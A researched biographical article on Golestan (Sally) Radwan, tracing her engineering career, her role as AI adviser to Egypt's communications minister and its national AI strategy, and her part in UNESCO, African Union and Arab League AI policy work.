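# Sally Radwan: from software engineer to AI policy adviser and UN official

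## Education and work in the technology industry

Golestan Radwan, who usually goes by Sally, is an Egyptian computer engineer. She worked for technology companies in Europe and the United States, then became AI adviser to Egypt's communications minister, and is now Chief Digital Officer at the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). Her last recorded company job was at Babylon Health, a London start-up, where she ran the AI products. Almost everything known about her years in industry comes from short biographies on the websites of conferences and international bodies. Several share their wording, so they are not all independent sources.

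Her name appears in several forms. Three biographical pages use different forms as their titles: UNEP's *Golestan (Sally) Radwan*, her official staff biography; ITU's *Golestan Radwan*, an August 2023 biography from the UN's telecommunications agency; and the OECD's *Sally Radwan*, a profile on an AI policy website. She is Sally Golestan Radwan in EnterpriseAM's *How the gov’t plans to grow the AI sector* (2022), an interview in an Egyptian business publication, and Golestan Sally Radwan on QCon New York's *Speaker* page, on a software conference's website. The jobs and degrees overlap enough to leave little doubt that this is one person.

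The most recent biography, Fudan University's *Golestan (Sally) Radwan* (July 2026), adds that she is a trustee of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science. In December 2025 the Charity Commission's official register, *Trustees THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE*, listed nine trustees but not Radwan. She may have joined in the first half of 2026, or the register may have been out of date, since charities update their own entries.

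### Degrees and doctoral research

Radwan has a BSc in computer engineering from Cairo University. According to UNEP, she also took an MBA at London Business School, and City, University of London awarded her an MSc in clinical engineering and healthcare technology management. Clinical engineers help choose hospital equipment, maintain it and keep it safe. Her biographies give no dates for the three degrees. The 2018 versions list only "University of London" for the MSc, as City is part of that federation.

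It is unclear whether Radwan has completed her doctorate. In June 2018 she was "currently finishing" a PhD in AI and computational biology, according to Papers We Love's *New York* (2018), the page for a talk she gave. Five years later, ITU described her as finalising a thesis at Royal Holloway, another University of London college, on AI explainability and its ethical considerations in metagenomics. UNEP's staff page and UNEP Copenhagen Climate Centre's *Golestan (Sally) Radwan*, both undated, also describe the thesis as unfinished. Fudan University lists "B.Sc., MBA, M.Sc." after her name and does not mention a doctorate. QCon New York prints "PhD in AI and Computational Biology" directly under her name, but according to the text below it she was still working on the degree. Eight years after she was close to finishing, there is still no sign of the doctorate, and so no good reason to call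 her Dr Radwan.

Metagenomics is the study of DNA from whole microbial communities. Researchers extract and read all the DNA in a sample of soil, seawater or gut contents, rather than growing one species in a dish. This produces a large jumble of DNA fragments. Software then joins overlapping fragments into longer stretches, groups the stretches that probably come from the same organism, identifies the organisms and works out what their genes do. The review *Harnessing machine learning for metagenomic data analysis* describes how machine learning now helps with each of these steps. Machine learning can also use the finished profile of a sample to predict, for example, whether the person who gave it has a particular disease.

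The most powerful models are also the hardest to follow. A neural network may classify samples well while nobody can trace how the abundance of several hundred bacteria led to a given answer, and the review warns that relying on such predictions in biology can mislead or do harm. *Artificial Intelligence for Microbiology and Microbiome Research* (2024) says that low interpretability is one of the things keeping these models out of medical decisions. It recommends two general-purpose remedies, SHAP and LIME. SHAP uses game theory to treat each input (here, each bacterium) as a player in a team, and works out how much the prediction changes, on average, when that player joins every possible combination of the others. LIME fits a much simpler model around a single prediction, so that a person can see what mattered in that case.

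Both methods explain the model rather than the disease. A high SHAP score for a bacterium means that it strongly influenced the model's predictions. The bacterium might cause the illness, result from it, or merely be common in the hospital that supplied most of the samples.

*Regulating genome language models*, a paper about AI systems trained on genetic sequences, describes an ethical conflict between transparency and privacy that probably also applies to microbial samples taken from people. Public genetic data represent some populations more than others, which can bias a model. Researchers can correct some of this bias if they know more about who gave each sample, but recording more about donors makes them easier to identify. The biographies give the subject of Radwan's thesis in a single line and don't describe its argument, so it is unknown how the thesis handles these issues.

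Radwan dealt with explainability as a technical question before she took it up as a government adviser. In New York on 27 June 2018, she presented *What does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, a paper by Doran, Schulz and Besold, in a talk of the same name for Papers We Love, a series of meetups at which speakers present a research paper, usually somebody else's. The paper distinguishes three kinds of system: those whose workings are hidden from the user, those whose workings a user can analyse mathematically, and those that output symbols, such as words, from which a user can build an explanation. The distinction matters for policy because a rule that only demands "explainable AI" leaves open which of these would satisfy it.

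### From network software to the cloud

Radwan's biographies name six employers between them, but no single biography names all six.

| Biography | Time in industry | Countries | Employers named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers We Love, 2018 | over 10 years before Babylon | Germany, UK, US | Canonical/Ubuntu, Avaya, NTT Data, Babylon |
| EnterpriseAM, 2022 | over 17 years | UK, US, Germany | Canonical/Ubuntu, OnApp, Babylon |
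| ITU, 2023 | 17 years | Germany, Austria, UK, US | Novell, Avaya, NTT Data |
| Fudan University, 2026 | over 17 years | Germany, Austria, UK, US | none |

Radwan's work at Novell, Avaya and NTT Data is the least documented. Novell was an American company that made software for running office computer networks. Avaya sells business telephone systems and call-centre software, and NTT Data, part of a Japanese telecoms group, builds and runs computer systems for other organisations. ITU lists Novell as "Novell GmbH", and GmbH is a legal form used in Germany and Austria, so that job was probably in one of those two countries. No biography gives a job title or date for any of the three. The most specific account, the OECD profile, says only that she held posts in engineering management, strategic planning and product management at companies including Avaya, NTT Data and Canonical, so it is unclear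 which kind of work she did at which company.

Radwan's cloud jobs are clearer because EnterpriseAM gives her titles. At Canonical she was cloud product marketing manager. A product marketing manager works out who will buy a product and how to explain it to them. Canonical publishes and maintains Ubuntu, a version of the free operating system Linux, and makes its money from security updates and support for businesses. OpenStack, an open-source project for building clouds, lists Canonical among its suppliers and describes Ubuntu as the most popular Linux version on public clouds.

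Radwan was vice-president of product strategy at OnApp, also in Britain, according to EnterpriseAM, the only source that mentions the job. OnApp's software let web-hosting firms and telecoms companies set up their own clouds and rent them out, so that smaller providers could offer something like Amazon's service. According to a company description in My TechDecisions, OnApp had 130 staff and more than 6,000 clouds in 93 countries. The company launched in July 2010, so she cannot have joined before then, but no other date is available for this part of her career.

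The different figures for her length of service may be compatible. "Over 10 years" in 2018 covers only the time before Babylon, which dates from 2014, so she can have spent about four years there at most. The later figure of 17 years is possible if "over 10" meant about 13, or if the later figure includes work after Babylon. In the United Nations' *Sally Radwan*, an interview from soon after she joined the organisation, Radwan says she spent over 15 years in the private sector, in five countries. The years fit the other figures, but no biography names more than four countries. The fifth could be Egypt, but that is a guess.

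The biographies from Radwan's time at the UN omit Babylon, OnApp and Canonical, the three companies where her job titles are known, and refer instead to "several executive positions" in the industry. Vice-president at OnApp and director at Babylon fit that description well enough, but product marketing manager at Canonical hardly does. Her titles at the companies that ITU and UNEP do name are not known, so the description cannot be checked there.

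### Babylon Health

Radwan's only private-sector job that certainly involved AI was at Babylon. EnterpriseAM gives her title as director of the AI Products Unit, and *Worldwide harmonisation AI can harm regional values*, an interview by the Dutch research institute Rathenau Instituut, gives nearly the same title. The fullest description of the job is in the 2018 biography, which Papers We Love, QCon New York and the OECD all print word for word. According to it, she led a team of doctors, engineers, AI scientists and designers building a mobile platform for medical diagnosis, "predictive health" and chronic disease management. No source gives her starting date, but she had left by late June 2018.

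Babylon launched in 2014 as a telemedicine provider and soon moved into AI diagnosis, according to Harvard's *The internal-external AI gap*, an essay by a Babylon employee, who counted 3 million users and around 400 staff by mid-2018. HIT Consultant's *UK Startup Babylon Health Raises $60M to Offer AI-Powered Chatbot* reported the funding round in April 2017. The employee's essay quotes Babylon's chief executive, Ali Parsa, predicting that diagnosis without AI would soon seem "ignorant, negligent and maybe even criminal".

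In a February 2018 presentation, *Models of Innovation in Health in the UK*, Babylon director Steve Donald described a platform for both sick and healthy people (Donald, 2018). It would sort sick people's cases by urgency and diagnose them remotely, and it would assess healthy people's condition and predict problems. Human clinicians would step in where necessary, and the AI would take over more of their work as it improved. Diagnosis and prediction, two of the three functions in Radwan's biography, match this description closely. The third, chronic disease management, normally means helping people keep a lasting illness such as diabetes under control. It is not clear how far Babylon had got with this by the time she left.

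The sorting step, or triage, worked in two layers, according to an account on the site of Best Practice AI. A user described symptoms to the chatbot, and a statistical model weighed the possible responses and chose one of six: call an ambulance, go to an emergency department, see a family doctor within six hours, see one within a week, go to a pharmacy, or manage at home. The second layer was a set of fixed rules for "red-flag" combinations of symptoms. If a user reported one, the rule determined the action, whatever the underlying cause. This is a sensible precaution because it does not rely on the model getting the diagnosis right, but it covers only the combinations that somebody thought to write down, and the patient depended on the model for everything else.

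In 2017, the National Health Service (NHS) began a trial of Babylon's system in London. People who rang 111, the non-emergency advice line, could wait to speak to a human or download an app powered by Babylon. Around 40,000 chose the app. Babylon also ran GP at Hand, a smartphone service whose chatbot could refer patients to a family doctor.

*Deceptive Stories About Scale* (2026), an article in the International Journal of Communication, criticises Babylon's dealings with the NHS from 2016 until the company's bankruptcy in 2023. It argues that Babylon's rush to grow undermined equal access to care and the authority of clinicians' judgement. Its most serious charge is that Babylon obscured what its AI and software products were to escape regulatory responsibility, and that it gained access to public data and closed them off. If that is right, the company's claims about what its AI could do,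 including Parsa's and Donald's, deserve considerable suspicion. But these arguments concern regulation and public services, and they do not establish how often the chatbot gave patients wrong advice, which would need clinical testing.

They also do not establish anything about Radwan. The period the article covers runs for five years after she left, and no source connects her with Babylon's dealings with regulators, its public claims or its use of patient data. According to her biographies, she led the team that built the product, but they give no results, so they cannot support a claim that it worked well, either.

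Babylon failed long after Radwan left. The company listed on the New York Stock Exchange in October 2021 and was in serious financial difficulty the next year, according to the campaign site NHS For Sale. In August 2023 it closed its American operations and put much of the British business into administration, a form of insolvency. A new division of the company eMed bought the British businesses that September and renamed the service eMed GP at Hand.

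After Babylon, Radwan planned to found her own company. According to the 2018 biography, she was working on an AI start-up "in stealth mode", industry jargon for keeping a young company's product secret. The OECD still publishes that sentence under her later title of ministerial adviser, probably because it reused the old text under a new heading, so the sentence doesn't establish that she ran the start-up alongside her government job. The biography doesn't name the start-up or identify any product, partner or investor, and the account of her career in EnterpriseAM's March 2022 interview doesn't mention it.

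## Adviser to Egypt's communications minister

Radwan's next known job was as AI adviser to Amr Talaat, Egypt's Minister of Communications and Information Technology. She started some time between late June 2018, when her biography mentioned only the start-up, and October 2019. No announcement of the appointment has turned up in English or Arabic from the ministry (MCIT) or the press. The earliest dated mention of her in the post is in Enterprise's *Communications Ministry to inaugurate first AI center in 1Q2020* (2019), a news item of 28 October. In it, "Saly Radwan", the minister's AI adviser, tells the press that Egypt will open its first AI research centre within three months.

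The ministry sometimes announces its advisers. Arab Finance's *Mahmoud Badawy named as Communication Minister’s advisor for digital transformation* (2024) summarises a statement in which Talaat gave another adviser a one-year term and a list of duties. No similar statement is available for Radwan, so people outside the ministry can't say what her terms were or how she went from product director at a London start-up to advising a minister in Cairo. She still held the post in March 2022. Talaat stayed until February 2026, when Raafat Hindi took over the ministry, according to Ahram Online's *El-Sisi swears in 23 cabinet members in wide-ranging Egyptian gov't reshuffle*.

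### The first national AI strategy

In November 2019 the Egyptian cabinet approved a National Council for AI, chaired by the communications minister and made up of government representatives and outside experts. According to *National Council for AI*, an entry in an OECD policy database, its job is to outline, implement and govern the country's AI strategy.

Two ministries began Egypt's first AI strategy in 2019 and the National Council for Artificial Intelligence published it in 2021, so some sources date it to 2019 and others to 2021. Talaat said on 1 December 2019 that a national strategy "has been set", according to Egypt Today's *Plans, achievements presented in Cairo ICT 2019* (2019). In 2021 he launched an online platform that included the strategy, as reported in Cairo Governorate's *ICT minister announces launch of AI platform*, and the Council's *Egypt National AI Strategy* (2021)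 dates from the same year. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Review of Egypt* (2024) refers to a 2019 strategy, but its bibliography lists the same file under both years.

EnterpriseAM wrote that Radwan "spearheaded" the strategy, and the UNEP Copenhagen Climate Centre credits her with leading its development and implementation. The National Council for Artificial Intelligence describes the text as the work of its Technical Committee, building on what the ministries had done in 2019. These accounts are compatible, since an adviser can lead a project that a committee approves, but it is unclear how much Radwan wrote or decided herself.

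Her fullest explanation of the strategy is *Egypt's AI strategy is more about development than AI* (2021), an article on the OECD's AI website that the OECD's review attributes to "Radwan, S." She wrote that the Egyptian side first asked whether the country needed an AI strategy at all, or should protect itself from technology that large foreign companies wanted to sell it. Many Egyptian industries still depend on large workforces. The Egyptian side concluded that AI would come anyway, and that Egypt would have more say if it joined the discussion early. The strategy therefore aimed to use AI for Egypt's own development goals and to promote regional and international cooperation on fair terms. Its mission was to "create an AI industry in Egypt".

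The plan had four pillars:

- **AI for government:** automating official procedures and using AI in government decisions.
- **AI for development:** applying AI in priority sectors, which at first were agriculture and water, healthcare, economic planning, manufacturing and infrastructure, and Arabic language processing.
- **Capacity building:** teaching people about AI, from the general public to specialists.
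- **International relations:** cooperating with other countries and speaking up for African and Arab interests.

Four "enablers" supported them: governance (law and ethics), data, infrastructure (such as computing power and networks), and an "ecosystem" of companies, universities and civil society.

Radwan called capacity building the cornerstone. Egypt had no reliable forecasts of how many AI workers it would need, so her team drew two pyramids, one for technical and one for non-technical jobs. The wide base represented the many people who needed basic knowledge, and the tip represented the few who needed advanced skills. The pyramids helped to rank the training programmes but could not show how many workers Egypt needed. The programmes included a pilot in ten schools, a nine-month diploma with the French college EPITA and a professional master's degree with the University of Ottawa.

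She also set out three principles on work. AI should enhance human labour, not replace it; Egypt should respond to threats to jobs by creating new ones; and the state must not abandon people who cannot retrain. Under the first principle, officials were to assess the likely effects of every AI project and ask whether AI was the best solution. As an example of what employers could do, she cited a telecoms company that had automated a whole department and found new roles for its staff, though she admitted that the case was exceptional.

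### Her views on jobs and general AI

In the first of two interviews, published on 20 March 2022, Radwan told EnterpriseAM that the strategy focused on narrow AI, which she described as advanced methods for finding patterns in data to predict or optimise something. The Council defined narrow AI as a system that performs one task at least as well as a person. It described artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do any task a human can, as hypothetical, with "no current path which can lead to it".

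This was a sensible guide to spending, because a ministry with limited money could build a crop map or an eye test with the methods then available. But it proved a poor forecast. By 2026 a single model can write software, do advanced mathematics and hold a conversation in Arabic, so "one task" no longer describes the best-known AI systems. Egyptian policy has also moved toward general-purpose systems. The second edition of the strategy includes a national foundation model, a large system that developers can adapt to many uses, according to *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator*.

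Radwan said that AI helped people rather than replacing them, and that it tended to create more jobs than it destroyed, though of different kinds. She appealed to "the data", but the published excerpts do not identify any. The strategy's figures are consultants' forecasts of economic growth, and an economy can grow while employment falls. The Council named rising unemployment as the most notable risk. Her claim remains a prediction, because the evidence available in 2026 does not settle whether AI creates more jobs than it destroys.

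AI is an aid in only part of the strategy. *An Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Strategies in Egypt* (2026), a critique by the Egyptian rights group Association for Freedom of Thought and Expression (AFTE), reproduces a chart from the strategy's first edition that shows three ways to divide the work: AI recommends and people decide, AI decides and people carry out the decision, or AI decides and acts alone. Driverless vehicles and automated traffic lights are examples of AI acting alone.

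On AGI, Radwan acknowledged that some people feared an AI that humans could no longer handle. She said "the data proves otherwise", because countries that adopt AI gain more value than they lose through effects such as job losses. But economic gains from existing systems are not evidence that people could control a much more capable one. EnterpriseAM printed edited excerpts, so she may have said more on the subject. In her 2021 article, she attributed public fear partly to science fiction and the word "intelligence" itself. By July 2026, AFTE, which still classed ChatGPT as narrow AI, was reporting growing concern about general systems that would be hard to control.

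### Three projects

In the second interview, published on 27 March 2022, Radwan described to EnterpriseAM what the ministry was building. Three projects were at different stages.

Plots of farmland in the Nile Delta are so small that it is hard to tell who owns what. One project used satellite images to find the boundaries of each plot and identify its crop. The last step was to calculate how much irrigation water each plot needed. Microsoft gave the project a grant, and the organisers of the Paris Peace Forum, a conference on international cooperation, chose it for presentation there. Radwan told EnterpriseAM that her side was still working on the water calculation, so the publication's claim in the same interview that the project had already improved water management looks premature. The OECD reported that by 2024 the ministry's Applied Innovation Centre had built systems for mapping land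 use and crops, and was working with the Agriculture Research Centre on water use and crop yields. This work probably continues the Delta project. The OECD gives no figure for water saved.

Hudhud, an app for small farmers, had already launched. Farmers could ask its chatbot what to plant and when, how to irrigate, how to deal with a pest, or what vegetables cost in different markets. It also sent weather alerts and advice based on announcements from the Agriculture Ministry. It is unclear what became of Hudhud. It is not on the OECD's list of what the Applied Innovation Centre had developed, and according to AFTE, the second edition of the strategy sets a virtual assistant for farmers as a goal. Either Hudhud did not last or the government wants something more ambitious, since the new assistant would advise on which crops to grow each year and where. AFTE asks how much responsibility for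 farming policy the ministry would keep if an app gave that advice. No user numbers are available for Hudhud, nor any evidence that farmers who followed its advice did better.

The eye-screening project was still in development in March 2022. Type 2 diabetes can lead to blindness, so patients should see an eye doctor once a year, but Egypt has 10 to 20 million people with diabetes and few eye doctors. The software checks a photograph of the patient's eye for early signs of damage and alerts the doctor who treats the diabetes. The OECD reports that by 2024 the Applied Innovation Centre had built the application and was preparing a programme to screen one million people. This is the clearest progress of the three projects, although a million is at most a tenth of Egyptians with diabetes. The OECD gives no accuracy figures, which matter because a patient whom the software wrongly clears may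 not see an eye doctor in time.

Radwan also mentioned work at an earlier stage. Her side was looking with the Justice Ministry at how to speed up routine civil rulings such as alimony payments, which EnterpriseAM described as easy to automate. She also described an online centre of excellence, modelled on Singapore's, that would help companies build a prototype before they invested their own money. She said this removed the risk from the first phase, though it would be more accurate to say that the state took on that risk.

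Radwan's own part in these projects is hard to isolate. The Applied Innovation Centre works in three-way partnerships, in which a ministry brings a problem and expert knowledge, a technology company provides training, and the centre works with both. The Egyptian government usually gets the right to use the product in Egypt, while the company can sell it abroad. The centre's R&D director has also advised the minister since 2020, according to *Noha Adly*, a conference biography from Les Rencontres Économiques, and the OECD names two further advisers, one for data governance and one for technology innovation. Radwan was the programme's public voice and may well have chosen priorities and found partners, but there is no evidence that she designed or built any of the three systems.

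The centre may also be the result of her 2019 announcement of a research centre, though no source connects the two. In 2024 the OECD found that Egypt had not yet set up the new AI research centres that the strategy proposed.

### The responsible AI charter

In her 2021 article, Radwan promised an Egyptian charter on responsible AI for that spring. She said it would draw largely on the OECD AI Principles, a set of international standards for trustworthy AI, and give organisations technical guidelines and ways to assess their systems. In March 2022 she told EnterpriseAM to expect it that summer. The Council launched it in April 2023, two years later than she had first promised. It is not known why the charter was delayed or how much of the final text Radwan wrote.

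The charter has 13 general principles and 16 guidelines for putting them into practice. Some match her article closely: government bodies should assess the impact of their AI projects, and AI should complement human workers except where the work is dangerous. Developers must tell users when they are dealing with an AI system, and a human must make the final decision. People harmed by a system should be able to challenge the outcome, using a plain explanation of the factors and logic behind it.

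That last requirement is hard to meet with large neural networks because of the explainability problem, which Radwan chose for her doctoral research. AFTE points to a similar difficulty in Egypt's 2026 guidelines on generative AI, which favour transparent "white box" tools, while the strategy relies on neural networks.

The charter also depends on other laws for its force. Its rules on personal data rest on a 2020 law, which gave the ministry six months to write the detailed regulations. These came out on 1 November 2025, according to AFTE, so for the charter's first two and a half years Egypt lacked the regulations it needed to enforce those rules.

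AFTE's strongest objection is to the charter's rule on job losses, which it fears will widen inequality. The charter allows job losses if the gains are greater and the owners of the AI system offer displaced workers other employment and temporary support. This rule is weaker than Radwan's principle that AI should not replace human labour. But she had also written that some people could not retrain, so she never assumed that everyone would keep their job.

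### Results and the second edition

The OECD published its review in May 2024. The ministry cooperated closely with the reviewers, who interviewed Radwan among others, so the review's criticism probably deserves more weight than its praise. The OECD commended the ministry for involving other ministries and outside groups in designing the strategy, but was more critical of its implementation. The strategy had no public budget of its own. Officials said that money had been available since 2020, but most of it went to MCIT, and other ministries had no clear instructions on what to contribute. Each project needed separate budget approval, and some stopped unexpectedly even though they had funding. Egypt's main science fund issued calls for AI research projects in 2019 and 2020 but did not repeat them.

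The Council had promised to set performance indicators and track them. Three years after the Council published the strategy, the OECD was still recommending targets, monitoring plans and a timetable for reporting results. In July 2026 AFTE asked what the first strategy had achieved that would justify extending AI to more sectors. There seems to be no public evaluation that could answer this. Middle East AI News, a newsletter written with the help of AI, credits Egypt's policy work with helping the country climb 49 places in an index of government AI readiness between 2019 and 2023. But a government can rise in such an index before any of its AI projects has helped a farmer or a patient.

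AFTE's main criticism is that the government is rushing to adopt AI without adequate protection for human rights. It judges Egypt's plans by the European Union's AI Act, which classifies several of the planned uses, including some in the courts, as high-risk. According to AFTE, the strategy's second edition includes using AI to assess legal claims and gauge public opinion, which could become a form of surveillance in Egypt, where the state already controls public opinion in various ways. AFTE also objects that officials consulted companies and technical experts but not civil society. The OECD, though much more favorable to the strategy, also recommended more engagement with civil society.

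Much of this criticism concerns a document published in 2025, after Radwan had moved to the UN, but some of it also applies to her work. The Council listed the "rapid adoption" of AI in government as a goal in the first strategy, and in 2022 she was already describing work on court rulings. AFTE overlooks that work when it presents the judiciary as new in the second edition. By 2024 Egyptian courts were using the Applied Innovation Centre's software to transcribe judges' sentences.

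The second edition covers 2025 to 2030. *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* lists six pillars: governance, technology, data, infrastructure, ecosystem and talent. An online summary of the Ministry of Communications and Information Technology's *Egypt's national AI strategy* mentions four. If six is right, the enablers of the first strategy have become pillars, capacity building continues as "talent", and international relations no longer has its own pillar. The new emphasis makes sense because the OECD had found shortages of computing power and skilled staff.

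The new targets for 2030 include 30,000 AI experts and more than 250 start-ups. Egypt had 21 AI start-ups in 2021. The second edition also sets a target of 7.7% of GDP for the whole information and communications technology sector. In 2022 EnterpriseAM had reported the same figure as a government forecast of what AI would contribute to the economy by 2030.

In September 2026 the planning minister, Ahmed Rostom, said Egypt had begun developing a national AI strategy with the OECD, according to Business Today's *Egypt works with OECD on five-year national AI strategy* (2026). It is unclear whether the new strategy will replace the 2025–2030 edition or add to it.

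## Representing Egypt in international AI negotiations

While advising Talaat, Radwan took part in international talks on how governments should handle AI. The best-documented talks were at UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, whose member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021. Egypt also proposed working groups on AI in the African Union and the Arab League. According to her biographies, she led both groups, but her work in them is less well documented.

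### Drafting the UNESCO Recommendation

UNESCO's member states called for a text on AI ethics in November 2019. In March 2020 the agency's Director-General appointed 24 experts from all of UNESCO's regions to write the first draft. Radwan told the United Nations interviewer that she belonged to this group. UNESCO's *Ethics of artificial intelligence*, a web page on the history of the text, lists her as one of the group's four vice-chairs and one of the six members who coordinated its working groups. She did not mention either role in the interview.

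UNESCO called the experts independent, although Radwan was working for a minister at the time. The trade publication Intelligent CIO reported that Egypt itself had won election to an advisory group on the text, probably a reference to her seat.

The experts worked online because of the pandemic and wrote a first version in six weeks, between late March and early May 2020. UNESCO then asked for comments and received more than 50,000, according to its *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The comments came from an online consultation with over 800 responses, regional meetings with over 500 participants, and workshops with about 500 more. Egypt's communications ministry hosted the meeting for the Arab states, and Talaat opened it. The experts began reviewing the comments in mid-August and finished the new draft on 7 September.

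Governments then took over. Forty-eight member states sent written comments, and 102 took part in formal online sessions in April and June 2021. The April session covered only a small part of the text, so negotiators met for 12 more days in June and worked through over 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs. UNESCO's General Conference adopted the resulting text that November. The text is dated the 23rd, but UNESCO's web page gives the 24th, the day the conference ended.

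Radwan said she took part in the whole process, including the regional consultations and the talks between governments. The only sources for her role in the talks are her own account and her ITU biography, which describes her as an expert and delegate of Egypt at UNESCO. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) lists the meeting's officers, none of them Egyptian, but not the ordinary delegates, and it attributes no position to Egypt. Her account is plausible, since she was a vice-chair of the drafting group and already worked for the ministry, which made her an obvious person to send, but it is unknown what she argued for.

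### What the Recommendation asks of states

In the adopted text, UNESCO (2021) asks states to take whatever steps are needed to put its principles into effect, including new laws, and to involve companies and other groups. The negotiators kept a provision that AI systems should not have legal personality, so a system could not hold rights or bear liability as a company can. They also agreed that openness may require sharing the code or data of an AI system that could seriously harm human rights. UNESCO was to develop methods for assessing a system's ethical impact and a country's readiness for AI, and offer them to interested states.

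The Recommendation is not legally binding. States apply it "on a voluntary basis", a phrase that Russia proposed and that several other states thought unnecessary because UNESCO recommendations are already voluntary.

Radwan told the United Nations that she had contributed technical expertise and the perspective of developing countries, which she felt "very strongly" should not be left behind. The text reflects that perspective. According to its preamble, low- and middle-income countries have been "underrepresented in the AI ethics debate", which risks neglecting local knowledge and fairness between countries. One of the text's objectives is fair access to knowledge about AI and to its benefits, with particular attention to what these countries need and can contribute.

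The sentence on underrepresentation was in the experts' draft of September 2020, so it came from the group of which Radwan was a vice-chair or from the consultations. But UNESCO had told the whole group to consider the needs of the global south, and no source records who wrote which sentence. The same applies to the passage on living in peaceful, interconnected societies, which draws on Ubuntu, the southern African philosophy that people are people through other people. A mention of the 1986 UN declaration on the right to development was added later, after Iran and other states pressed for it in the negotiations.

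The experts' draft also mentioned the African Union's and the Arab League's working groups on AI, which Egypt had proposed. Governments cut the passage to avoid long lists, so the adopted Recommendation does not mention either group.

### The African Union working group

In October 2019 the African Union's communications ministers met in the Egyptian resort of Sharm el-Sheikh. Talaat called for a group of African experts to develop a common approach to AI, according to the African Union's *Ministerial Report* (2019). Egypt also became chair of the ministers' committee for the next two years, so it was well placed to pursue the idea. In the African Union's *2019 Sharm El Sheikh Declaration* (2019), the ministers asked member states to set up the group to study a common African stance on AI, a training framework for the continent, and a think tank to recommend joint projects.

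According to Egypt Independent, Radwan promoted the plan at the Cairo ICT conference, where she said Africa needed a unified voice on data protection, AI ethics and training.

The group first met in Cairo on 3 and 4 December 2019. Its members compared how Algeria, Cameroon, Egypt, Ethiopia and Uganda were approaching AI, and discussed an AI observatory and a measure of countries' readiness, according to *African Bodies*, a short DataGuidance news item. They met again online in February 2021, which some sources call the first meeting because they count the Cairo one as a consultation. The main result of the two meetings was a "Common Africa Position Paper" on the continent's priorities for AI, according to Intelligent CIO Africa's *Egypt hosts second meeting of African AI Working Group*. The meeting in that title was a later one, held in Cairo, probably around the end of 2022, and Radwan may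 have left the ministry by then.

It is not certain that Radwan chaired the group. ITU and the UNEP Copenhagen Climate Centre both credit her, in identical wording, with having "championed and led" the African and Arab groups. The OECD names Egypt as chair of both without naming a person. *Amr Farouk Safwat*, an undated profile on the OECD's AI website, identifies Safwat as the current chair of the African group and the official who manages the Egyptian ministry's relations with African organisations. He also chaired the experts' side of the ministers' committee from 2019 to 2021, so he was involved from early on, but the profile doesn't give the date he took over the working group. Radwan may have chaired it before him, or "led" may mean that she was in charge of Egypt's initiative.

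### The Continental AI Strategy

The working group contributed to the Continental AI Strategy, which the African Union adopted in July 2024. The *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), published that May, lists the group in its acknowledgements alongside African Union agencies, regional organisations and UN bodies. The African Union Commission coordinated the drafting, and UNESCO gave technical and financial support.

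In November 2024 Talaat said Egypt had led about 20 African countries in writing the strategy, according to Daily News Egypt's *Egypt hosts 2nd Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. But Yilma and Wodajo (2025), in *Strategy as Governance*, an academic article on African AI policy, say they heard little of the working group after February 2021. In May 2022, they write, it emerged that the African Union's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, was drafting a strategy with a separate panel of experts. It was unclear whether this was part of the process that the ministers had begun at Sharm el-Sheikh. The agency also produced its own white paper and roadmap, as described in IDRC's *Towards an Africa-wide strategy for artificial intelligence*.

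The strategy therefore probably had several sources, including the Egyptian-led group. Radwan had left for UNEP by August 2023, before the last year of drafting. She helped to start the process, but no source links any part of the final strategy to her or to the group's position paper.

### The Arab League working group

Egypt also proposed the Arab group in 2019, according to *Arab AI Working Group* (2025), an entry in an OECD policy database. The group's task was to develop a common Arab strategy, adopt suitable regulations and write a guide to using them. Few records of its early meetings are available. By June 2025 it had reached its eleventh meeting, which Hoda Baraka, another adviser to the Egyptian minister, chaired, the Arab Federation for Digital Economy (2025) reported. Officials from Arab ministries and the Arab League attended, along with representatives of ITU, UNESCO and other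 organisations. They discussed the final draft of an Arab code of AI ethics and a plan for carrying out the Arab AI strategy.

The League had announced that strategy in January 2025, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt proposes Arab AI Council to unify policies*. The group very likely helped to write the strategy, since it existed to produce one and was planning how to carry it out five months later. The group's link to the League's ethics charter, approved in July 2025, is less clear. The charter came from ALECSO, the League's education and culture organisation, and may or may not be the code that the group had discussed in June. Both documents appeared at least a year and a half after Radwan left the ministry, and it is unknown how much of her work remains in them.

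### The OECD, ITU and WIPO

In March 2021 Egypt became the first Arab or African country to adhere to the OECD AI Principles. Egypt is not a member of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, but non-members can sign up to the principles. Five of them set out values such as fairness, transparency and accountability, and the other five are recommendations to governments on research, digital infrastructure, regulation, skills and international cooperation. Like the UNESCO Recommendation, the principles are not binding.

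In *Egypt partakes in drafting OECD Recommendations on AI*, Alaa El-Din reported that the Egyptian ministry had helped draft the OECD's AI principles. This is hard to reconcile with the OECD's adoption of the principles in 2019, two years before Egypt signed up to them. Alaa El-Din also reported that Egypt had translated the principles into Arabic and become an observer at the Global Partnership on AI.

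In *Egypt's AI strategy is more about development than AI*, Radwan cited the principle on cooperation and argued that international organisations should help governments carry out policies as well as suggesting policies to them. Egypt got some of this help through a three-year programme, agreed with the OECD in October 2021, to support its reforms. One result was the OECD's 2024 review of Egyptian AI policy, although a review mostly provides suggestions rather than help with carrying them out.

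Her article, her interview for the review and her OECD profile show that Radwan worked with the OECD, but not that she negotiated Egypt's adherence. ITU's biography describes her as an expert and delegate at the OECD, ITU and WIPO, the UN agency for patents and copyright. It gives no meetings, dates or topics, so it is unclear what she did at ITU and WIPO.

### Her case for a common position

Radwan explained the purpose of the regional groups to EnterpriseAM in March 2022. She argued that a few countries dominate AI and that inactive countries do not get "a seat at the table" when others write the rules. In her view, African and Arab states should therefore join the discussion and take a common position to have more influence.

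This combines two claims, one about getting a seat and one about having influence once there. The first is only partly right. UNESCO chose its 24 experts for geographical balance, so Africa and the Arab states would have had seats even if they had done little. Geography also mattered when the UN appointed a 40-member scientific panel on AI in February 2026. According to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the panel has members from Egypt and at least seven other African countries. Being active may still help a country get a seat ahead of others in its region, and Egypt had one both times.

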